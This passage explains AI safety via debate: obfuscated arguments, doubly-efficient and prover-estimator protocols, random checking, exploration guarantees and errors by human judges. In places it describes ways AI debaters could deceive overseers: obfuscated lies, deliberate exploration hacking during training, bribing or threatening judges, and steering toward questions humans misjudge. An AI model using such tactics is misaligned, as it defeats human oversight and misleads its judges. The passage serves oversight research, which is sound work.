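An unwritten commitment is harder to verify, however. Another reader gave the example of a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions about it. The first player can cheat without contradicting any earlier answer by switching to another word that fits them all. Writing the word down at the start would prevent this. If the questioner relies on copies of the first player instead, they have to ask for the word itself, or ask enough questions to show that the copies have different words in mind.

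### When honest answers differ

Honest debaters can contradict their copies too, because a later answer may use information that the copy doesn't have. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a hotel is close to the beach. Bob later reveals that the traveller uses a wheelchair and that the path has steps. If Bob then asks both Alice and her copy whether the traveller can easily reach the beach, Alice says no and her copy says yes. Both answers are honest, but they look like a contradiction when Bob quotes them together.

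Bob's question could include the missing information, although 200 characters may not be enough. The rules could also restrict cross-examination to what a speaker meant by a statement at the time, since later discoveries do not change that. But the speaker may never have considered a borderline case. One reader of the 2020 write-up warned that a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates would probably answer differently.

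Repeating a question increases this risk. If an honest debater's copies give the same answer 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will differ. Bob can then quote only that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would make clear that the differing answer is rare, but would take more of his time.

Such slips can decide a debate because the team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught misleading the judge should therefore lose. This rule spares the judge from weighing two whole arguments, but Barnes and colleagues worry that it may not reward a debater for becoming somewhat more honest, which could make honesty harder to learn.

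They also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. A debater's answers should be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with those of its own copies. They compare the game to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If a team always plays rock, its members match but the other team can predict their move. If each member picks at random, they match only a third of the time.

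### Checks in debates between language models

A program can check a quotation's wording more easily than its meaning. The 2019 rules let debaters label a piece of text and refer back to it, and the judge could trust that the reference was accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a program marks the quotations that match the hidden text word for word. This catches invented quotations but not equivocation. If an airline's website says "direct flight", Alice's quotation passes the check whichever meaning she gives it.

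*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) classifies the attacks that debaters make under cross-examination by whether they target premises, conclusions or the steps between them. In debates between an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist", with an adjudicator that applied only logic, each side made about 25 attacks on average. About 16 were against premises, 8 against steps and fewer than one against conclusions.

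Equivocation does not fit neatly into these categories. If "direct" means "non-stop", Bob should attack Alice's premise that the flight exists. If it means "without changing planes", he should attack the step from the flight to the arrival time. A program that labels his attack must therefore first determine what Alice meant.

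## Winning strategies that are too costly to find

Bob may have a winning strategy but be unable to find it. Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the answer to follow. Exactly one is false, and Bob wins if he disputes it, because the judge can check whichever sub-claim he disputes. But if Bob can't tell which one is false, he has to guess, and Alice's false answer wins 99% of the time. If the judge can't check the disputed sub-claim directly, and Alice splits it into 100 more with a single flaw that Bob again can't identify, his chance of winning falls to 1 in 10,000.

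### Obfuscated arguments

In their debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They thought these "obfuscated arguments" might be an important limitation of debate, and they had no remedy for them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states the problem exactly. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and answers each one. One answer is wrong, and both debaters may know that there is a flaw, but neither can feasibly compute which answer contains it. Alice needs little computation to produce such an argument, but Bob needs an infeasible amount to refute it.

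The standard example is a debate about whether a large number N is prime. A computer can test this quickly without finding any factors. If N is a prime larger than 2, for instance, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 221 the remainder is 16, so 221 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 13 and 17. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this calculation, works for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors of such a number is much harder. If it is the product of two large random primes, no known method is fast enough, and RSA encryption relies on this.

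Suppose N is a product of this kind with 600 digits, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs the test and knows that she is wrong. To win, he must pick an interval that contains a factor, then a smaller interval within it, and so on for about 300 rounds until a single number remains. This amounts to factoring N, which neither debater can do, but only Bob needs to do it to win.

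The judge can't solve the problem by believing Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument. A very heavy penalty for each exposed lie might deter Alice in theory, because a dishonest Alice loses 1% of debates and an honest one loses none. But if the judge also wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice loses 1% of debates and a dishonest one loses about 2%, so the penalty would fall on honest debaters half as often as on dishonest ones.

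### A procedure both debaters can run

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscated arguments by not letting Alice choose how to split her claim. Both debaters receive a fixed procedure for answering the question, which may include questions to the human oracle. Theorem 5.1 covers the deterministic case, where the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. (The protocol for varying answers appeared earlier, with the stochastic simulation problem.) If the procedure takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, there is a debate protocol with these properties:

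- The honest debaters need time O(T log T), meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T.
- The verifier needs time O(S log T).
- The verifier puts only a constant number of questions to the human oracle, however large T is.
- The honest side always wins, even if the other side has unlimited computing power.

The protocol repeatedly halves the disputed stretch, as in the debate about a long simulation. Bob has enough compute to play it because he can run the procedure himself. In each round, he starts from the memory states Alice has given and checks which half is wrong. If the procedure has about a million steps, he runs a million steps in the first round, half a million in the second, and fewer than 2.1 million in total. After 20 rounds, one step remains. If the memory holds 1,000 bits, the verifier reads about 20,000 bits and checks that step.

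The method depends on having a fixed procedure that is short enough to run. In the debate about N, that procedure could be the Miller–Rabin test. Alice would then have to defend the test's arithmetic, and Bob could refute her. The theorem would also hold if the procedure tried every number below N as a factor, but T would then be so large that the honest debaters could not finish.

The procedure may also be a check on something Alice has found. In Theorem 7.1, she first supplies a witness, such as a solution or a plan, and the debate is about whether it passes the check. If she claims that N is not prime and knows a factor, the check is a single division. The time limit for honest debaters doesn't include the time needed to find the witness.

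Older results in complexity theory show that a powerful system can convince a weak verifier of very hard claims without an opponent. But these results require an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that they fail when some steps are questions to a black box, such as human judgement. Competition between two debaters makes up for this limitation.

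The main limit of doubly-efficient debate is that someone must be able to write out the reasoning. The theorems cover only computations that a person could check by reading the complete record, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this record can be far longer than a version that only an AI system can check. If its length grows with the cube of the shorter version's length, an argument of 10,000 steps for an AI system becomes one of a trillion steps for a person, which no debater could feasibly write out. For example, a debater that wrote a piece of software would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

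Alice could instead split the short version into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, until a person can check a single part. The debate would follow only one path through the resulting tree. But Alice would then be choosing the sub-claims again, so the problem of obfuscated arguments would return.

### Probabilities for sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice choose the sub-claims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a debate runs as follows:

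1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol makes a random draw from his estimate, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
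4. The protocol draws one combination from these probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true (1) or false (0).
5. If Alice said that Bob's estimate was too low, she earns this result minus his estimate. If she said it was too high, she earns his estimate minus the result. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
6. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues with Bob's estimate for it.
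7. At the last level, the human judgement replaces the random draw.

Now suppose Alice uses the false argument with 100 sub-claims. Bob knows that her answer is wrong, so he gives it a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Every combination that the protocol can draw contains one false sub-claim, so the result is 0. This matches Bob's first estimate, and Alice earns nothing.

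Alice next picks a sub-claim and says that 99% is too low. She earns 0.01 if the judge finds it true and loses 0.99 if he finds it false. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is, her average reward is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Her average is also 0 if she says "too high". She therefore can't win without knowing where the flaw is, although not knowing protected her earlier.

The same estimates also cause a problem when Alice is honest. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and she knows it. A dishonest Bob can claim that one of them is false and give each a 99% probability of being true. When the judge confirms a sub-claim, Alice earns only 0.01, so Bob loses almost nothing by denying a true answer.

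The protocol therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε. In the argument with 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, and the conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each answer has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 research papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of these 66 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

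Bob can deny this claim in two ways, and both cost him about 0.26. In each case he starts by giving the claim a probability of 0, and Alice says that this is too low:

- If Bob then gives honest estimates for the papers, the random draw makes the claim true. This differs from his first estimate by 1. The protocol multiplies the difference by 1/ρ, so Alice earns 17/66, or about 0.26.
- If he keeps his estimates consistent, he has to treat at least 17 of the 66 papers as wrong. His estimate for at least one of them is then too low by 17/66. Alice picks this paper, the judge confirms it, and she again earns about 0.26.

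In longer debates, each round counts ρ times as much as the one before. Bob may gain from lying in early rounds, but Alice earns a larger reward when his estimates finally conflict with each other or with the judge.

Theorem 6.1 gives two guarantees for a debate with d levels of sub-claims. First, on all but a small share of questions, an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, regardless of Bob's strategy or computing power. Second, for every strategy Alice may use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. The tolerance η can be arbitrarily small, but Bob's computation grows with 1/η². Only the first guarantee requires stability.

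This implies that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where she commits first, provided that her arguments are stable and she can answer their sub-claims on nearly all questions. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other gives the best response to it. Alice commits first here because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers.

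These assumptions are demanding. For a guarantee of 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. With ρ = 4 and three levels, each assumption may then fail on at most one question in 25,600. The tolerance η must be equally small, so the factor 1/η² in Bob's computation is about 655 million. His computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the general guarantee is useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

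The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't supply a way to build him. Its algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and corrects them whenever Alice could use some strategy to tell them apart from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can no longer gain on average from the remaining errors. But each correction requires knowledge of the true answers, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that this algorithm "cannot be run", and training has to find Bob by other means.

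The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other sub-claims. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, she loses. This makes the protocol cautious rather than unsafe, but it excludes many mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. One suggestion is to have a computer check the mathematical parts and use debate for the rest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out that Alice might also use a term differently in different sub-claims, as with "direct" in the debate about the flight, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim would not notice.

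### Checking at random

Li and colleagues handle the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol. Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and does not have to estimate how likely any claim is to be true.

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Together, her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
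3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. The debaters repeat this for the chosen sub-claim. After d levels, the human judge checks the last one.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the answers. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all were reversed. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight he can use.

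Take an argument from three studies:

| Alice's argument | Bob's weights | Fractional block sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false answer if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three support the claim, and all three must | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Two support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| All three support the claim, and a majority is enough | ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 | 2/3 |

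In the last row, a single error doesn't change the majority, so every sensitive block contains at least two studies. A weight of ½ for each study is therefore enough, and the total is 1.5. Bob doesn't need to know which studies are flawed, because he picks each one with probability ½ ÷ 1.5 = 1/3. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of her three answers are false, and he picks one of them with probability at least 2/3.

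The same calculation works for any rule that combines sub-claims. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of the d levels, Bob's random choices lead from a false claim to a false final answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose ρ is 4, Alice splits each claim into 99 parts, and there are three levels. The complete tree ends in 970,299 sub-claims, but Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64 in each debate. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie. If she is lying, Bob has at least a 90% chance of catching her within 147 independent debates.

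Backward induction showed that debaters who hear every statement gain nothing from random choices if they can work out the best move. Bob's deterministic winning strategy is to pick a false sub-claim, but he may be unable to find one. If he always picked the first sub-claim instead, Alice could put her lie in another one. Choosing at random protects him because Alice can't predict which sub-claim he will pick.

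In the debate about N, Alice's argument from 100 intervals has a sensitivity of 100, so she loses at once if the limit is 4. She would also lose if she used this argument for a number that really was prime, so an honest Alice needs a different one. She could apply the Miller–Rabin test with 99 random values and claim that N passes most of the tests. A prime passes all of them, while a composite number fails each with probability at least 3/4. If N passes all 99, at least 50 results would have to be wrong to change the majority, so the sensitivity is only 99/50, or about 2.

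Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol limits the chance of error on every question, not just on average. Its honest strategies are also dominant, meaning neither debater can do better by adapting to the other. Alice's strategy still requires her to find a stable argument and answer its sub-claims correctly.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and the final questions are all different, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time must ask at least 0.8ρᵈ of those questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 52 questions. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and gets honest help from Bob. With fewer questions, there is always some sensitive block that the checker is unlikely to examine, so it could miss a lie there.

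A better protocol would therefore have to exploit something about how people reach their judgements. For exact computations, a verifier can exploit the code. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgement, but leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. They also describe 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi in which a single system can convince the verifier without an opponent in some cases, such as when the computation still gives the right result even if a small share of the oracle's answers is corrupted. This method needs the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can choose her sub-claims during a debate.

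### Learning from verdicts

A strategy that needs little computation may still be hard to learn. Most theoretical work assumes that the debaters know how the judge will rule. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the debaters know only that the judge comes from a given set, and they have to learn from the verdicts which judge they face. In each round they receive a question, Alice proposes an answer, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict, but the debaters never learn the correct answer.

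In one example, Alice and Bob debate the same yes-or-no question in every round. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments, and Bob replies "yes" or "no". If Alice uses the convincing argument, the judge rules for the true answer whatever Bob says; otherwise, the judge accepts Bob's reply. At first, nobody knows which answer is true or which argument is convincing.

Alice picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeps it while she wins, and tries another when she loses. If Bob always contradicts her, every combination loses except the right answer with the convincing argument. On average, she loses 1.5 rounds before she finds it and gives a wrong answer in one of them, because one of the three losing combinations pairs the right answer with the unconvincing argument. If Bob always agrees with her, she can win forever with the wrong answer and the unconvincing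 argument. She starts with this combination a quarter of the time, so in 1,000 rounds she gives at least 250 wrong answers on average.

Bob has a reason to contradict Alice only if his training objective rewards it. If he minimises his worst-case number of losses, every strategy is equally good, because an Alice with the convincing argument could beat him in every round whatever he does. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* therefore proposes that he minimise regret, which here counts only the losses he could have avoided, so agreeing with Alice when she is wrong counts against him. The number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' total regret.

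Debaters may still be unable to achieve low regret. In another example, each new question has its own convincing argument, which Alice can only guess, but a single unknown fact determines all the correct answers. Opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half the rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. For deterministic cooperating debaters, the paper defines a "debate learning dimension", which equals the lowest limit on mistakes that they can guarantee. If this dimension is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

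It is less clear how to train debaters to cooperate in this way. Opposed debaters can be rewarded using only the judge's verdict, but cooperating debaters are meant to make few mistakes, and a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't count mistakes and reward the debaters accordingly.

Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. If the dimension is d and the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some problems every learner must make a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised method keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16kd, so this lower bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never fall that far.

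Even when the debaters know the payoffs, self-play may cycle, as when honest debaters forget how to expose lies. Low regret brings the players' average play close to an equilibrium, but their current play may be far from it. In the matching game, Alice may learn to say "yes" because Bob does, Bob then switches to "no", and Alice follows him. Over the cycle, each says both words equally often, as at equilibrium, yet at any moment each is predictable. A developer who keeps only the latest version of a model gets the strategy from one point in the cycle rather than the average strategy.

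Li and colleagues' protocol might reduce this danger on Bob's side, because he only has to do a calculation and make a random draw. For small arguments, an ordinary program could do both without losing the ability over time.

### Exploration guarantees

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show about training before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a company. One copy answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, for example for 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, and returns a research paper. The argument rests on four claims:

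1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small during use, because debate training continues.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Theorems about protocols mainly support the second claim, but they also help with part of the first, since they can show that suitable debaters exist within realistic limits on computation. The developer must then show that training has settled, for instance by showing that further training brings little improvement. The hardest part is to show that the debaters have not settled on strategies that look best only because they never tried better ones.

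Training can stop at such a point by accident, and the safety case sketch offers no good evidence against this. It treats deliberate avoidance (exploration hacking) as the main danger, but calls this "mostly a hunch". It excludes more elaborate manipulation of training by the model because it assumes the system is only slightly superhuman.

The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards from untried strategies. It lists several early ideas for obtaining them:

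- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate what the debaters should at least be able to achieve.
- Keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was not holding back.
- Look for structure in a model's weights which suggests that certain extra training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

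With this approach, the developer doesn't have to define or detect scheming, only to show that the model gets nearly all the reward it could. More exploration under a bad reward can lead to more convincing lies, so the approach helps only if the reward favours true answers.

If Alice's arguments are obfuscated, meaning they contain flaws that nobody can find, training Bob further won't change her reward, just as it wouldn't if her arguments were true. The developer can therefore treat a stable reward as evidence of honesty only after adopting a protocol that removes the reward for obfuscated arguments.

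## The human judge as the rule that decides the winner

In a formal game, the winner is a fixed function of the finished play. In the game with four complete plays, that function is the table of verdicts. In AI debate, a human judge decides the winner instead. The judge may rule differently on the same transcript from one day to the next, and nobody can write down in advance how the judge would rule on every transcript. Theorists therefore replace the judge with a simpler model, and their results depend on which model they choose.

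### Mathematical stand-ins for a person

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time program, H. It always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, and the debaters can in principle study its code.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* splits the judge into a verifier and an oracle. The verifier is a program that runs the debate and works out the result. The oracle answers single questions that need human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. As in the protocols described earlier, the oracle's answers may be fixed (deterministic) or random (stochastic). The debaters have to predict these answers from what they learned in training. Only the verifier's questions go to human raters, so the number of these questions determines how much human judgement a training debate needs.

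In both versions, the oracle also defines the right answer. A claim counts as true if the agreed procedure accepts it based on the oracle's answers. If every rater overlooks the same flaw in a study, the study counts as flawless under the theorem. Completeness and soundness therefore guarantee that the debate agrees with a very long human review, which may be wrong.

Kovařík and Carey define the truth independently of the judge. Their model contains a set of possible worlds and a measure of how far each answer is from the truth in each world. The judge is a parameter of the game, and the game fixes the legal answers, the arguments allowed at each point, when the debate ends, the debaters' rewards, and which single fact someone checks at the end. Changing the judge therefore changes the game, and a strategy that wins under one judge may lose under another. The debate error is the distance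 between the winning answer and the truth, and it can be large even if both debaters play perfectly.

### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey study this error in a simple model based on the MNIST game. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function of these features. A feature debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see the whole world and simultaneously state an answer between 0 and 1.
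2. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them. Chance decides who starts.
3. The judge knows how likely each world was beforehand. He updates correctly on the revealed features and arrives at an expected value for the answer.
4. Each debater earns the opponent's distance from this value minus its own distance.

The model leaves out lies about features because the judge can check one feature and would punish a lie that the opponent pointed out. His only reasoning error is to treat the features as a random selection, ignoring why the debaters chose them.

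The true answer wins if it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a hotel is suitable only if it meets ten conditions. It meets all ten, but the judge starts out thinking each has a 50% chance of being met. Alice says that the hotel is suitable and has five turns, so she reveals five of the conditions, while Bob reveals only irrelevant details, such as the colour of the curtains. The judge now thinks there is a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that the hotel is suitable. A debater who foresees this does best by answering "3%" from the start, so with perfect play both debaters give this wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey call such a question unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

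On other questions, the judge's answer can change until the last fact is revealed. Suppose a light is on if an odd number of ten switches are up, and the judge gives each switch only a 1% chance of being up. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is up, the judge changes his mind. His confidence that the light is on rises from 9% to 92% after the first such switch and falls to 7% after the second.

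A dishonest debater can also use up the honest side's turns. For example, if Bob reveals that the road to the hotel floods in February, Alice has to use a turn to reveal that there is a second road. If each objection takes several turns to answer, the judge may run out of patience before Alice has made her own case.

The truth does better when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each piece then multiplies or divides the judge's odds by a fixed factor, so both debaters present their strongest pieces, and it doesn't matter who starts. Suppose the odds are even at first. Alice has three pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds in her favour by 8, 4 and 2. Bob has one that divides them by 4 and five that divide them by 2. With two turns each, the judge arrives at (8 × 4) ÷ (4 × 2) = 4, or odds of 4 to 1 for Alice (80%). All the evidence together would give 64 ÷ 128, or odds of 1 to 2 (33%).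 The error comes entirely from weak evidence that Bob had no turns left to present, so it would disappear with six turns each.

Short debates can also work when some features matter much more than others and each statement narrows a feature down, as naming the city narrows down an address. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, Kovařík and Carey's bound on the error shrinks to 1/16 of its initial size after each debater has taken 16 turns, and to about 1/1,000 after 100 turns each.

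They also show that if reversing the order of speakers changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still be wrong, as in the hotel example, where the judge arrives at 3% whoever speaks first.

### Independent noise and shared mistakes

Human judges also make mistakes of reasoning, and a panel can correct these only if its members make different ones. Suppose five judges each rule correctly 70% of the time, independently of each other. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

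10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If 101 judges are each right about 70% of debates and make their errors independently, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. But if all the judges are wrong about the same 30% of debates, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many judges there are.

A real panel is likely to make both kinds of error. Suppose the judges all make the same mistake in 10% of debates and err independently in the rest, and each is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is then right 83% of the time, almost as often as with fully independent judges, but no panel, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time. One can therefore tell little from a small panel's accuracy about how many mistakes its members share.

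*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats only systematic errors as a problem, because random ones should average out during training. In its setting, a model simulates the human judges, so systematic error can come from the judges' mistakes about reality and from the model's mistakes about the judges. The sketch requires a limit on both errors but does not settle how low the limit must be.

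Prior beliefs are one source of shared error. When Carro and colleagues used the model Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate helped if the judge's prior belief was correct and hurt if it was wrong.

### How debaters find a fixed mistake

Debaters influence which question the judge has to decide. If questions were instead chosen at random, a mistake about 10% of them would reduce accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the prime-counting debate, suppose again that the judge's only mistake is believing that 9 is prime. He is then wrong about one number in 16, or about 6%.

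Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes. At first she places the extra prime at random among the ten numbers that are not prime, and Bob follows the false counts to that number each time. She wins only when the number is 9, which the judge mistakes for a prime, so she wins one debate in ten. Training reinforces the moves that won, until she leads every debate to 9. The judge then decides every debate wrongly, though he is still wrong about only 6% of the numbers. The game still meets every formal condition, because none of them refers to the truth.

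Alice can't exploit random errors by choosing where to place the extra prime. If the judge has a 1/16 chance of misjudging any number, independently each time, Alice wins 6% of debates wherever she places it. A majority vote of five independent rulings reduces this to 0.2%.

The MNIST experiment shows a similar effect with a trained judge. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were fairly scattered across the digits. The lies that succeeded in debate mostly involved 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only non-zero pixels, so the honest side couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. One could also train the judge during the debates, but they warn that this would assume knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without.

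*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem when AI systems do safety research. Optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Different systems may also make the same mistakes because they share weights, data and training methods, which would make it less useful to have one check another.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. The argument "All birds lay eggs, and hens lay eggs, so hens are birds" sounds fine because its conclusion is true. The same argument is obviously bad with "snakes" in place of "hens".

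Irving and colleagues worry about what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and a debate follows only one line of argument. They infer from the PSPACE theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own abilities limit what debate can achieve. They don't know whether people are above this threshold, and suggest five remedies in case they are not:

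1. Use a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
2. Give better judges more weight. One can identify them by how well they agree with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or by separate tests. In 1997, Stanovich and West partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
3. Change the instructions or the conditions. People can score higher on science tests when the instructions focus on knowledge rather than belief. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and one study found that strong negative emotions reduced the bias.
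4. Find out which questions people can't judge confidently.
5. Teach people to judge better, or let them practise.

A majority vote removes only independent errors. Comparing judges with the majority can make shared errors worse, because it gives the most weight to those who share the majority's mistakes. Separate tests avoid this, as long as someone knows the right answers. Irving and colleagues also expect the debaters to influence the judge's bias, which would help only if bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

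Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities. If the evidence is independent, this starting error shifts the odds only once. A judge who starts at 16 to 1 against a true claim will come to favour it if the evidence multiplies the odds in its favour by more than 16, and a longer debate may supply enough evidence. If the judge misjudges the evidence itself, a longer debate can increase his error. If he multiplies the odds by 4 for each worthless anecdote, he will multiply them by 1,024 after five anecdotes.

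A debater may not need evidence to win. Kovařík and Carey point out that it could try to bribe or threaten the judge, which can work even if the debater can't keep its promises, as long as the judge believes it can.

### Proposals for systematic error

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. Irving (2025) offers a partial answer in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, measured against some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. He then lets Bob select a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution and, whenever the debate puts one of them to a person, replace the answer with any other.

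If neither debater has computational limits, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors of this size. In the earlier example, where a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, an ε of 10% lets Bob change nine answers. If 66 papers support the claim, Alice wins because at least 57 answers will still support it. If 55 papers support it, Bob can reduce the count to 46, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could correct the judge's answer about 9, but he could also deny that 13 is prime, so an honest Alice would also lose.

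The set of questions is usually too large for Bob to write down. Irving's solution, which borrows from cross-examination, is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question for a person comes up, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer, and then resets him. It also tests Cliff on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. Irving concedes that Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance.

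It is also unclear which distribution of questions to use when measuring how often people are right. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions from the remaining 1%. A developer can observe which questions the debates lead to, but would still have to assume that people rarely get these wrong.

A reader, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, which bases ε on usefulness rather than safety. Wei Dai also suggested that the questions relevant to one topic may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could replace every relevant answer.

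Other proposals depend on knowing where people go wrong. The safety case sketch suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes building known cognitive biases into adversarial training, and modelling judges with signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell true from false separately from a general tendency to answer "true".

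Earlier successes may also make human judges look better than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and concluded that simple oversight methods had probably worked partly because the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Why a black box calls for two debaters

Two theorems that suggest Alice might not need an opponent fail when some steps are questions to a black box, such as human judgement. IP = PSPACE means that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, and can convince it of a false one only with small probability. The PCP theorem shows that one can rewrite a proof so that reading just three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful check.

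The proofs fail with a human judge because they turn logic into arithmetic. For example, "A and B" becomes a × b, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The verifier can then ask about values that have no logical meaning, such as a = 5 and b = 7, and a lying prover finds it hard to keep such answers consistent. One can calculate these values from a program's code but not from a person's judgement, because there is no formula for how a person decides, for example, whether a study is flawed.

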